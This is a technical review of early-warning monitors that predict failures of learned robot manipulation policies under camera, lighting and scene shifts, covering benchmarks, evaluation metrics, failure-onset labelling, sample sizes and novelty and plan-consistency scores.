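# Early warning of failure in learned robot policies when sensory input shifts

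## How a robot policy fails under changed input, and what a monitor does

Many robots now learn tasks such as folding a towel or stacking blocks from recorded human demonstrations. Training produces a policy, a program that turns camera images into motor commands. A policy can fail when the camera, the lighting or the scene differs from the demonstrations. Its movements may look normal for some time before the failure shows. Early warning means running a second program, a monitor, beside the policy to raise an alarm while a person can still take over or the robot can still stop. Researchers also call this runtime failure detection or failure prediction. Most work concerns robot arms that handle objects, and most tests run in simulation.

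### From camera image to robot action

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the policy as a function whose inputs are one or more camera images, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, and often a written instruction. Its output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output actions. OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters and public weights, appears in many monitoring studies.

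OpenVLA produces actions much as a language model produces words. It divides the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and emits one token per dimension. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that starts from random numbers in the shape of an action sequence. A network takes these numbers and the camera images and estimates the noise in the numbers. The policy subtracts some of that noise and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds to produce a usable sequence. Flow matching also starts from random numbers, but its network outputs a velocity, a direction in which to move them, which the policy follows to a finished action. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in frontier systems. One such model, π0.5 from 2025, was still a common starting point for new policies in November 2026, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*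 (2026).

The random start lets the policy sample one route instead of averaging several. In one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on the left or the right. A policy that averaged the two routes would run into the block. Sampling complicates monitoring, because a healthy policy may produce quite different actions from the same image.

After planning a chunk, the policy usually executes only the first part, then takes a new image and plans again. Control engineers call a system closed-loop if its actions depend on current sensor readings and open-loop if they don't. Chunking combines the two. The policy uses feedback when choosing each chunk but not while executing it, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If an object slips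 just after planning, the robot continues with the old plan until it plans again. A monitor that reads the policy's outputs also gets no new information until then.

### How a small visual error grows

If someone knocks the camera a few centimetres to one side, the mug appears in a slightly different part of the image. The policy has learned to link places in the image with positions of the arm, so it sends the gripper a little wide. The next image shows the gripper beside the mug, a position that few demonstrations contain because the people who recorded them seldom missed. The policy's output for that image is even less reliable, and the gripper closes without grasping the mug. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports OpenVLA runs in which the policy then issued commands to lift and carry an object the gripper had not secured, or repeated corrections that changed nothing.

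Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, isolated this feedback loop by changing only the image. The simulator's physics, the instruction and the rule for success stayed the same, and paired runs began from identical states. A black rectangle over part of the image cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. The rectangle changed nothing in the simulated world, so it could lower the success rate only by changing the policy's actions.

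Errors can also compound without any change to the camera. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Zhang and colleagues compare a policy's error on the expert's own runs with its error when it controls the robot. They call the compounding exponential if the second error exceeds the first by a factor on the order of C to the power T, where T is the number of steps and C is a constant above 1. If C is 1.02, the factor over 200 steps is about 50. They prove that such growth occurs with continuous actions even in some simple and apparently harmless systems, whereas with discrete tokens it is at most polynomial.

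These are worst-case results and don't apply to many systems. Zhang and colleagues also prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback, as an arm roughly is when a fast low-level controller tracks its position commands. Chunking therefore dampens error growth but makes the policy slower to respond to unexpected events. The proofs assume that the policy receives the exact state of the system. A displaced camera violates this assumption and adds a new error at every planning step.

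### The kinds of shift that researchers apply

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the changes into seven kinds and applied them to LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, in its usual form and in a version without a wrist camera.

| Shift | What changes | Success with wrist camera | Success without |
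|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the external camera | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor or table | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Sensor noise | Motion blur, defocus, fog, distortion as through glass | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a displaced target object | 77.1% | 72.3% |
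| Robot start | Initial joint angles | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Instruction | Wording, with the same task | 81.5% | 73.2% |

Studies commonly report the last two rows alongside the rest, although they are not changes in the scene or the camera. The seven do not include occlusion, where something blocks part of the view, as Mahato and Ren's black rectangle does.

Much of the difference between the two columns arises because the camera shift moves only the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one undisturbed view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external image, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. The layout row combines two kinds of change. Adding objects made little difference to several policies, but moving the target object greatly reduced their success.

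A shift is relative to the training data. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds and noise, and its success under camera shifts rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Those camera angles differed from the test angles by only 5°, so the test views were nearly familiar. In the benchmark's standard protocol, as *DIVA* (2026) describes it, the policy trains on unshifted demonstrations alone and attempts each of 10,030 altered tasks once. *ΔWAM* (2026), a model that predicts future observations as well as actions, reached 87.8% success overall after training on the official demonstrations, but only 60.9% under camera shifts and 58.4% under layout shifts. Newer policies fail less often, but they still fail in a large share of attempts under some ordinary changes.

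### Unfamiliar input and failure

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training or reference data. A monitor that raises an alarm for every OOD input will give false alarms and miss some failures, because policies often succeed on unfamiliar inputs and sometimes fail on familiar ones. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore sort runs into four groups, by outcome and by whether the experimenters had changed the conditions. A useful failure score has to rank failures under familiar conditions above successes under changed ones, and a score that measures only novelty can't be expected to do this.

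Both of those groups occur in practice. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, gave a real robot a crumpled towel to fold, with a spatula lying beside it, although the demonstrations contained neither condition. The robot usually failed, but it could succeed. In the other direction, a policy that samples its actions can draw a bad one in a familiar scene. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, add that some failures may come from inconsistent planning, with nothing visibly odd in the image. Mahato and Ren's OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs with no alteration to the picture whatever. (They also report no failures at all in 100 runs with rescaled colours. That is hard to square with the 43, and it is weak evidence that colour shifts are harmless.)

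In the largest count of this kind, Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks under the same seven kinds of shift, with 20 runs for each combination of task and shift. Of the 1,400 runs, 649 failed. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% under layout changes to 77.5% under camera changes. All 70 combinations produced both successes and failures, so knowing the kind of shift helps predict the outcome of a run but doesn't determine it.

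These rates depend heavily on how severe the experimenters made each shift. With a shifted camera, OpenVLA succeeded in 22.5% of runs in Zhu and colleagues' tests but in only 1.1% in Fei and colleagues'. The shift also doesn't explain every failure. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed about a quarter of the unaltered LIBERO runs, so some of its failures under layout changes (27.5% of runs) would probably have occurred anyway.

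Zhu and colleagues' counts also let us work out how well a good novelty detector would do as a failure monitor. Their classifier labels the input as familiar or shifted before the robot moves, and it separates the two well. It flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 shifted runs, including 604 of the 649 that failed (93%) and 580 of the 751 that succeeded (77%). Stopping the robot at each flag would have interrupted most of the shifted runs that were going to succeed.

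In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) had already tied novelty to performance by counting new environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy performs worse there, on average, than in training. But their test needs the results of finished runs, so it cannot warn of a failure while the run is still under way.

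### Score, threshold and alarm

During a run, a monitor computes a failure score at each step, which is meant to be higher when failure is more likely. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which may be fixed or vary over the run. The score may use the images, the policy's internal activity or the actions. Zhu and colleagues' predictor, for instance, combines the type of shift with the run so far. The monitor does not change the policy, and what happens after an alarm is a separate decision.

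Nine invented runs show how researchers grade such a program. The threshold is 0.60, and failure onset is the step where the decisive mistake becomes apparent.

| Run | Input | Outcome | Highest score | First alarm | Failure onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shifted | Failure | 0.92 | Step 40 | Step 70 |
| B | Shifted | Failure | 0.81 | Step 95 | Step 80 |
| C | Familiar | Failure | 0.66 | Step 110 | Step 130 |
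| D | Familiar | Failure | 0.38 | None | Step 90 |
| E | Shifted | Success | 0.74 | Step 35 | – |
| F | Shifted | Success | 0.55 | None | – |
| G | Familiar | Success | 0.47 | None | – |
| H | Familiar | Success | 0.31 | None | – |
| I | Familiar | Success | 0.22 | None | – |

The detection rate is the share of failed runs with an alarm at any time, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm at any time, here one of five, or 20%. A single brief spike counts as an alarm, as in run E.

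Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Here those are 75% and 80%, so balanced accuracy is 77.5%. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a policy succeeds in 95% of its runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as that of a monitor that always raises one. Zhu and colleagues' novelty detector, used as a failure alarm on their shifted runs, would have a balanced accuracy of about 58%.

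AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure case, with 0.5 as chance. Four failures and five successes make 20 pairs. Runs A and B outscore all five successes, C outscores four and D two, so the failure scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would lower the detection rate to 50% and the false-alarm rate to zero, but the AUROC would not change. A high AUROC means that the scores rank the cases well, but it does not identify a workable threshold. Mahato and Ren rank single steps, whereas Zhu and colleagues rank whole runs at a given step, so their figures are not directly comparable.

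None of these measures depends on when the alarm came. Run B counts as a detection even though its alarm came 15 steps after the mistake. The alarm in run A came 30 steps before the mistake, so it predicted the failure, while the alarm in run B only recognised it. Recognising a failure can keep a robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to prevent the mistake. Römer and colleagues point out that a monitor could score well on accuracy by waiting until the last step of every run to decide, and could get a perfect detection time by raising an alarm at the first step.

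Whether an alarm predicts a failure or recognises one already under way depends on what the monitor has to foresee. Mahato and Ren target the 15 steps before a logged event, such as a dropped object, while Zhu and colleagues target the final outcome. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, with a changed background, nothing looked wrong at step 60 and the predicted risk was 42%. The robot hardly moved from about step 68 to step 180, and the run reached its limit at step 220. An alarm at step 150 would have predicted the official outcome 70 steps ahead, but it would also have recognised a stall that was already about 80 steps old.

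## Collecting test runs under shift and labelling when failure begins

To judge a monitor, researchers need recorded runs with known outcomes. They also need to know when each failure began, so they can measure how early the monitor warned of it. The demonstrations that trained the policy supply neither, because people record them to show the task done correctly under familiar conditions. Researchers therefore run the trained policy under deliberately changed conditions, record what happens and label the results.

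### Three benchmarks built on LIBERO

The standard LIBERO tests produce few failures. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks with only slight differences in where the objects start. Three extensions of LIBERO introduce larger changes.

LIBERO-Plus applies one of the seven kinds of shift already described to each task. *ViewDreamer* (2026) counts from 1,076 to 1,601 tasks per kind, with sensor noise having the most. Each task has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Fei and colleagues set the levels from the success rates of four policies, so a level does not correspond to a fixed physical change. The levels still reflect difficulty for a newer policy, the one in *Leap-VLA* (2026), which succeeded in 80.4% of level-1 tasks and 53.3% of level-5 tasks. Outside a benchmark, shifts can occur together. When Fei and colleagues applied two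 at once to OpenVLA-OFT, it did worse than the separate effects would predict, so results on single shifts may not carry over to combinations.

LIBERO-PRO changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Some policies that Zhou and colleagues tested seemed to replay memorised movements. When the experimenters took the target bottle off the table, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. Scores on this benchmark need careful interpretation. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that the public release contains two different position tests and no scene files for changed surroundings, so researchers have to generate those scenes themselves.

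In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place an extra object between the camera and the target. Their 2,000 tasks hide the object the robot must move, the object's destination, or both. They measure severity as the fraction of the target's visible area that the obstacle hides, (A_full − A_visible) / A_full. Unlike a black rectangle drawn on the image, a solid obstacle might make the task impossible, so they replayed the original demonstration in each altered scene and kept only the scenes where it succeeded. Without such a check, the scene rather than the policy may cause some of the failures in the data.

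The table shows how π0.5 performs on all three. The LIBERO-Plus figures come from *CogACT2* (2026), the LIBERO-PRO figures from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) and the last figure from Li and colleagues. Training and cameras differ between the sources, so only large gaps between benchmarks mean much.

| Benchmark | Shift | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Lighting | 96.2% |
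| LIBERO-Plus | Background | 94.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Sensor noise | 89.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Object layout | 84.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Instruction wording | 80.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera | 78.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Robot start | 73.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Object appearance | 96.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Instruction wording | 95.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects swapped | 20.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Different task in the same scene | 0.75% |
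| LIBERO-Occ | Hidden target, no wrist camera | 40.6% |

Other recent policies show a similar pattern on LIBERO-Plus. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) reports 85.2% overall, against 84.4% for π0.5. Results vary more on LIBERO-PRO. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded in only 18.1% of runs with swapped objects and 21.5% with a different task. The reasoning model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* reached about 57% on both, but it did much worse than π0.5 when only the objects' appearance or the wording changed (60.2% and 73.3%). On LIBERO-Occ, the five existing policies that Li and colleagues tested succeeded in 40.6% to 57.1% of runs, although all exceeded 88% on plain LIBERO. Access to the wrist camera raised their success by 22 to 46 percentage points.

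In these three benchmarks, the change is present from the first image, so a monitor can look for it before the robot moves. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 20 changes that begin during the run, for example while the robot approaches or grasps an object. A monitor that checks only the first image cannot detect these changes.

### Successes and failures under the same shift

A shift is useful for testing a monitor only if the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails under it. If every shifted run fails and every familiar run succeeds, a monitor that merely recognises the shift gets a perfect score. OpenVLA comes close to this under Fei and colleagues' camera shifts, where its success rate is 1.1%. Very easy conditions are also a poor test because they produce too few failures to detect. For this reason, *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a monitor that reads a VLA's internal activity, excludes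 a task on which the policy succeeded 98% of the time.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran the π0.5 policy 500 times on each of 12 combinations of task suite and LIBERO-PRO shift. Success rates ranged from 11.0% to 97.8%, so the hardest combination produced 55 successes and the easiest produced only 11 failures. Detecting one more of those 11 failures raises the detection rate by about nine percentage points.

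Some researchers get enough failures by mixing conditions. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, worked with two policies that rarely fail on LIBERO, so they combined equal numbers of plain and occluded runs. One of the policies, π0.5, failed in 110 of 500 runs. This mixture gives an advantage to any monitor that recognises occlusion. If, for example, 10 of the 250 plain runs and 100 of the 250 occluded runs failed, a program that raises an alarm whenever something blocks the view would detect 91% of the failures, with false alarms in 38% of the successes. Its AUROC would be 0.76, although it has no information about how any run is going. Computing AUROC separately for plain and occluded runs removes this advantage, and the program would score 0.5 in each group.

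Successful runs under shift also give a monitor examples of harmless differences. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines successful runs across 63 combinations of policy, task suite and perturbation, and finds that the perturbations that reduced success most also tended to change the behaviour of the runs that still succeeded. A monitor whose only examples of success come from familiar conditions may therefore raise false alarms on unusual but successful runs.

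The choice of runs should not depend on their results. Zhu and colleagues chose the starting states for their 1,400 runs without looking at outcomes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that the evaluation program in one version of LeRobot, a public robotics library, breaks this rule by skipping a starting state after each success. The paper also reports that π0.5's success rate on LIBERO differed by 7 to 14 points depending on whether the robot executed 5 or 50 actions before planning again. Researchers therefore need to collect new test runs if they change a policy's settings.

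### What to hold out

A monitor that learns from examples can memorise them, so researchers test it on runs kept out of its training. The choice of these runs determines what researchers can conclude from a good test result.

| Held out | Still shared with training | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Tasks, starting states, shifts | The monitor copes with the policy's random choice of actions |
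| Starting states | Tasks, shifts | It works on new attempts at known tasks |
| Tasks | Skills, shifts | It works on tasks for which it has no examples |
| Skills | Shifts | It works on unfamiliar kinds of movement |
| Shift types | Tasks, skills | It works under kinds of change absent from its training |

All variants of one starting state must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the plain version of a run is in the training set and the occluded version is in the test set, the monitor has already been trained on almost the same scene and movement.

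Podolinsky and colleagues built three splits of increasing novelty for their monitor, VLA-TuG. They took 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, another extension of LIBERO, and described each by its skill, such as stacking objects or pushing a button, and by a signature that combines the skill with the kind of target, spatial relation, landmark and task length. For example, putting a bowl to the left of a bowl drainer has a different signature from putting it on top of a shelf.

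- The new-task split holds out 43 individual tasks. Their skills and signatures can still occur in training.
- The new-signature split holds out 56 tasks, including every task with a given signature. The parts are familiar, but the combination is new.
- The new-skill split holds out one of eight skills at a time, which removes between 9 and 59 tasks. The monitor has no examples of that behaviour.

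Podolinsky and colleagues then divide the runs from the remaining tasks, using 65% to train the monitor, 15% to choose between versions of it, 10% to set the alarm threshold and 10% for a final test on familiar tasks. Testing the threshold on the same runs used to set it would make the measured error rates too low.

The difficulty of the test splits did not quite follow the intended order. Podolinsky and colleagues score each monitor by its average early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. VLA-TuG scored about 68% on familiar tasks, 40% on new tasks, 47% on new signatures and 39% on new skills. A split described as more novel may still contain failures that are easier to detect.

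None of the three splits holds out a type of shift. Zhu and colleagues held out whole tasks but trained on all seven of their shift types, so their results do not show how the predictor would handle a type it had not seen. Lee and Har set their alarm threshold on successful runs from plain LIBERO and applied it unchanged to every LIBERO-PRO shift, which is a stricter test.

### Deciding when a failure began

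A simulator can automatically label a run as a success or failure by checking whether it reached the goal. The onset of failure needs a separate definition.

One option is a rule that logs an event. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can record the step at which an object falls from the gripper, as in the dropped-object events that Mahato and Ren try to predict. Such rules are easy to apply and consistent, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody specified, and they may log a drop from which the robot recovers. Some failures involve no accident. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X runs, 37% of the failures involved the wrong object, which the arm may handle well. A rule for these failures would have to specify the correct object for every task.

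On a real robot, someone or something has to review the video to find when failure began. For *SAFE*, people marked the time when, in their judgement, the robot failed or needed intervention. The second condition provides an onset for runs without a distinct mistake, such as when the robot freezes, but it also makes the label depend on the reviewer's patience. A more cautious reviewer would mark an earlier onset, which shortens every monitor's lead time. *FailPoint-X* (2026) uses an interval that contains the onset, so the reviewer does not have to identify the exact frame.

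Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model to label when failure begins. In a first pass over the whole video of a failed run, the model returned a type of failure and an approximate time. In a second pass, it selected a single frame from a slowed clip around that time, and in a third, it briefly described every three-second stretch. They define the start of failure as the earliest point at which the responsible mistake becomes apparent. If there is no such mistake, they follow *SAFE* and use the time at which an operator would take over.

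This cost about one cent per failed run, a low price that matters because 1,537 of the 3,180 simulated runs in the public data set failed. A model that sees only video may still misjudge whether the gripper is touching an object, or mistake a visible consequence for its cause. Having two people independently label a sample would show how much the model's labels differ from theirs and how much theirs differ from each other.

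The labels also show that the time available for a warning varies with the type of mistake. In the LIBERO-X runs, wrong-object mistakes became apparent after 5.8 seconds on average, and placement mistakes after 21.9 seconds.

### How label errors become lead-time errors

Lead time is the time of failure onset minus the time of the first alarm, so an error in the onset label changes the lead time by the same amount. Suppose the gripper loses an object at 11.0 seconds, the alarm comes at 11.5 and the label puts the onset at 12.0. The recorded lead time is +0.5 seconds instead of −0.5, so a late alarm counts as an early detection. Labels that are consistently late therefore favour monitors that react just after a mistake. Random labelling errors tend to cancel in the average lead time but can still bias the early detection rate. If most alarms come shortly after the true onset, these errors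 will turn more late alarms into early ones than the reverse.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested this sensitivity by moving every onset 1 and 2 seconds later and scoring the same alarms again. On held-out LIBERO-X tasks, a 2-second move added 2.1 to 2.4 points to VLA-TuG's early-detection score and 3.5 to 4.0 points to that of one version of the *SAFE* monitor. VLA-TuG's rank on those tasks did not change. STAC, a monitor that compares successive action plans, gained much more. On held-out tasks from π0.5's mixture of plain and occluded runs, its score rose from 36.4% to 53.2%, moving it from fourth place to second. On the real robot, the *SAFE* monitor overtook VLA-TuG after a 1-second move. Small differences between monitors can therefore depend on how quickly the labeller recognises a mistake. The researchers moved the onsets only later, so the test does not show what would happen if the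 original labels were already late.

Interval labels show the uncertainty about when failure began. An alarm before the interval is early and one after it is late, wherever in the interval failure began. Researchers can report alarms inside the interval separately.

A timeout is a particularly poor choice of onset, because the robot reaches the time limit as a result of something that went wrong earlier. In Zhu and colleagues' stalled run, an alarm at step 150 would get a lead time of 70 steps, although the stall had begun about 80 steps before the alarm. Using the timeout as the onset also makes every alarm count as early, so the early detection rate equals the detection rate, and even a monitor that only counts steps can look predictive.

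The step limit is partly arbitrary. The base policy in *FailPoint-X* succeeded in 77.2% of runs on a set of LIBERO-X tasks with a limit of 1,200 steps, but in only 62.2% with a limit of 1.1 times the demonstration length, so the outcome of about 15% of runs depended on the limit. Podolinsky and colleagues use the end of the run as the onset of failure only if the robot behaves sensibly but too slowly. This applied to 0.2% of failures on LIBERO-X and 2.7% of π0.5's failures in the mixed set, so it can hardly affect their results. Where such runs are common, it is safer to count them separately and exclude them from the lead-time figures.

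### How many runs are enough

Suppose a monitor raises no alarm in n independent successful runs, with a threshold fixed beforehand on other data. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, the probability of this result would be 0.95 to the power n. This probability first falls below 5% at 59 runs, where it is 4.8%, so researchers need at least 59 runs without an alarm to put the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, zero alarms in n runs put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence. If there is one false alarm, the 5% limit requires 93 runs in total. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without any alarm.

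Tests on real robots are often smaller. Lee and Har's test has 30 successes and 20 failures. A monitor that raises no alarms in 30 successes could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5% at the same confidence. Harder shifts require more attempts per success. In the combination where π0.5 succeeded in 11% of runs, collecting 59 successes would take about 540 attempts.

These calculations assume independent runs. A run of 200 steps counts as only one test, because it has one outcome, its successive images are nearly identical, and one slip affects everything after it. Runs of the same task are also correlated, because they share objects, movements and typical mistakes. A standard formula gives the effective sample size as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten tasks, 20 successful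 runs of each and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, which is too few for the 5% limit even with no false alarms.

Treating variants of the same task as independent can overstate the certainty of a comparison between policies. *Homeward* (2026), which presents a method for correcting camera shifts, reports a gain of 15.1 points for OpenVLA-OFT on the 1,599 camera variants of LIBERO-Plus, with a p-value below 10⁻³¹. Taken at face value, that p-value implies a margin of error of at most about 2.5 points. But the variants come from only 40 tasks, and resampling those tasks gave a 95% interval from 7.6 to 22.9 points, about three times as wide as the p-value implies. *HOG-WAM* (2026) reports a gain of 4.1 points under camera shifts, which would be statistically significant if all the variants were independent, but the interval from resampling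 tasks included zero.

To resample tasks, researchers draw tasks at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set. They keep all the runs and steps of each task they draw, recompute the false-alarm rate or AUROC, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If the claim concerns only new attempts at the same tasks, researchers can instead resample whole runs within each task.

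Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. *SAFE*'s LIBERO tests hold out three tasks at a time, and resampling three tasks with replacement can produce only ten different combinations. *SAFE* therefore repeats the experiment with other randomly chosen held-out tasks. Repeating it with new random seeds but the same held-out tasks adds much less. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that their three repeats of the new-task split all use the same unseen tasks, as do the three repeats of the new-signature split. The spread between those repeats reflects changes in the monitor's training and calibration, not how much the result would vary with other tasks.

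## Signals that need no examples of failure

Failed runs are hard to collect and label, and on a real robot they can break things, so researchers have built many monitors from successful runs alone. Such a monitor scores how far the current run departs from the successful ones, either in the policy's input, mostly camera images, or in the actions the policy plans. A monitor can also alter the policy's weights slightly and check whether the planned actions change.

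### Scoring how unfamiliar the input is

A policy's image encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that the policy uses to plan its actions. In the five tasks that Römer and colleagues studied, embeddings had between 64 and 512 numbers. A novelty score computed on the raw images performed much worse than one computed on the embeddings. They attribute this to the encoder being trained together with the policy, so that it drops visual details that don't matter for the task.

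Their score uses random network distillation (RND), in which two neural networks take the embedding as input. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, so its output for a given embedding is arbitrary but fixed. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on embeddings from successful runs. On other embeddings, the two outputs may differ because the predictor was not trained to match them. During a new run, the score is the distance between the two networks' outputs for the current embedding.

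Xu and colleagues introduced another score, logpZO, in their monitor FAIL-Detect, which applies flow matching to observations instead of actions. A network learns velocities that carry observations from successful runs to a standard Gaussian distribution, centred on zero. During a run, the monitor follows these velocities from the current observation to an end point Z and uses the squared length |Z|² as the score. In two dimensions, a familiar observation might end at (0.6, −0.8), which gives a score of 1, and an unfamiliar one at (3, 4), which gives 25. The same network can also give the probability density of the observation itself, but this requires adding up the divergence of the velocities along the whole path, which is hard to estimate when observations have many dimensions.

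The Mahalanobis distance needs no extra network. The monitor's builder passes the training data through the policy once, records a feature vector f for each observation, and computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The score of a new observation is (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations that are unusual relative to the training data. If the features are independent, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 2.

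Seligmann and colleagues use this distance in VLA-FAIL, a monitor for VLAs that takes features from the policy's last layer, just before it outputs an action. In a flow-matching policy, those features also depend on the random numbers from which the action starts, so they vary even when the image doesn't. VLA-FAIL therefore draws one set of random numbers, reuses it every time, and reads the features at the first step of the flow. It stores a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action chunk and uses the largest of the distances. A single pooled mean and covariance did worse on all six of their real-robot tasks.

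They also compared the three scores on identical features. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all alarm thresholds, what share of alarms are correct and what share of failures the monitor catches. A perfect monitor gets 1, and an uninformative one gets roughly the share of runs that fail. For π0.5, RND reached 0.73, logpZO 0.76 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.72. For X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, the figures were 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91. Preparing the Mahalanobis score took 70 minutes, against 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of formula. When RND used features from ordinary random starts instead of the fixed start, its result for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

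### FAIL-Detect's comparison of nine scores

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks. To create the shift, they raised the external camera by 10 cm partway through the run. They evaluated familiar and shifted runs separately, using two measures of accuracy, which gave 16 comparisons for the flow-matching policy. logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of them, RND (here given both observations and actions) in 10, and STAC, which compares successive action plans, in 9. A score based on the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar embeddings ranked in the top three in only 3, fewer than the five or so expected by chance.

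These rankings are only relative. Picking the best of the proposed scores for each test after seeing the results gives an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. Anyone who has to choose a score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also tested the scores on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, using 50 test runs rather than the 2,000 they used in simulation. logpZO ranked in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons, RND in 8 and the clustering score in 7. When thresholds were set using only familiar conditions, most scores flagged nearly every run under shift, including the successes. The researchers note that many of those successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Thresholds set using successful runs in the changed setting worked better, but this requires collecting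 such runs for each new setting.

In two published examples, logpZO raised an alarm as a mistake happened rather than before it. Its score jumped in one task as a square part slipped from the gripper, and in another as a hammer fell during a handover between the arms.

### Comparing successive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC (statistical temporal action consistency). A policy might, for example, plan 16 actions, execute 8 and plan again. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same time steps, so they should roughly agree if the policy is working well.

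A single pair of plans can differ simply because the policy samples its actions, so STAC draws a batch of plans at each planning step, 256 in Xu and colleagues' tests. It then measures the statistical distance between the previous batch and the new one over the time steps both cover. One such distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The failure score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run.

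Agia and colleagues tested STAC in a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar size and shape, STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes. Three scores based on embedding similarity also detected every failure, but they flagged every success too. On a real robot that pushes a chair, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures, with one false alarm in 10 successes.

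Adding up the distances lets STAC pick up a slight but persistent jitter. The sum also grows as the run goes on, and failed runs usually last longer. Römer and colleagues found that summing over the whole run produces late alarms, mostly because of that extra length. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm only after an average successful run would have finished.

STAC has another weakness when several routes are open. Before the robot commits to one, half of the sampled plans may go left and half right, and one step later all may go right. The two batches then differ sharply although nothing has gone wrong. In Römer and colleagues' three simulated tasks, all of which offer such choices, STAC detected 9%, 35% and 49% of the failures.

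Drawing 256 plans is also slow. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC, against 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for logpZO. VLA-FAIL includes a similar signal, action chunk consistency, that takes less computation because it needs only the plans the policy already produces. It measures the average distance between the unexecuted part of the previous plan and the new plan, then divides by the extent of the planned movement, so a mismatch of one centimetre counts for more in slow, precise work than in a fast reach. Heavy smoothing over time keeps a single change of plan from raising an alarm, but it also delays real alarms.

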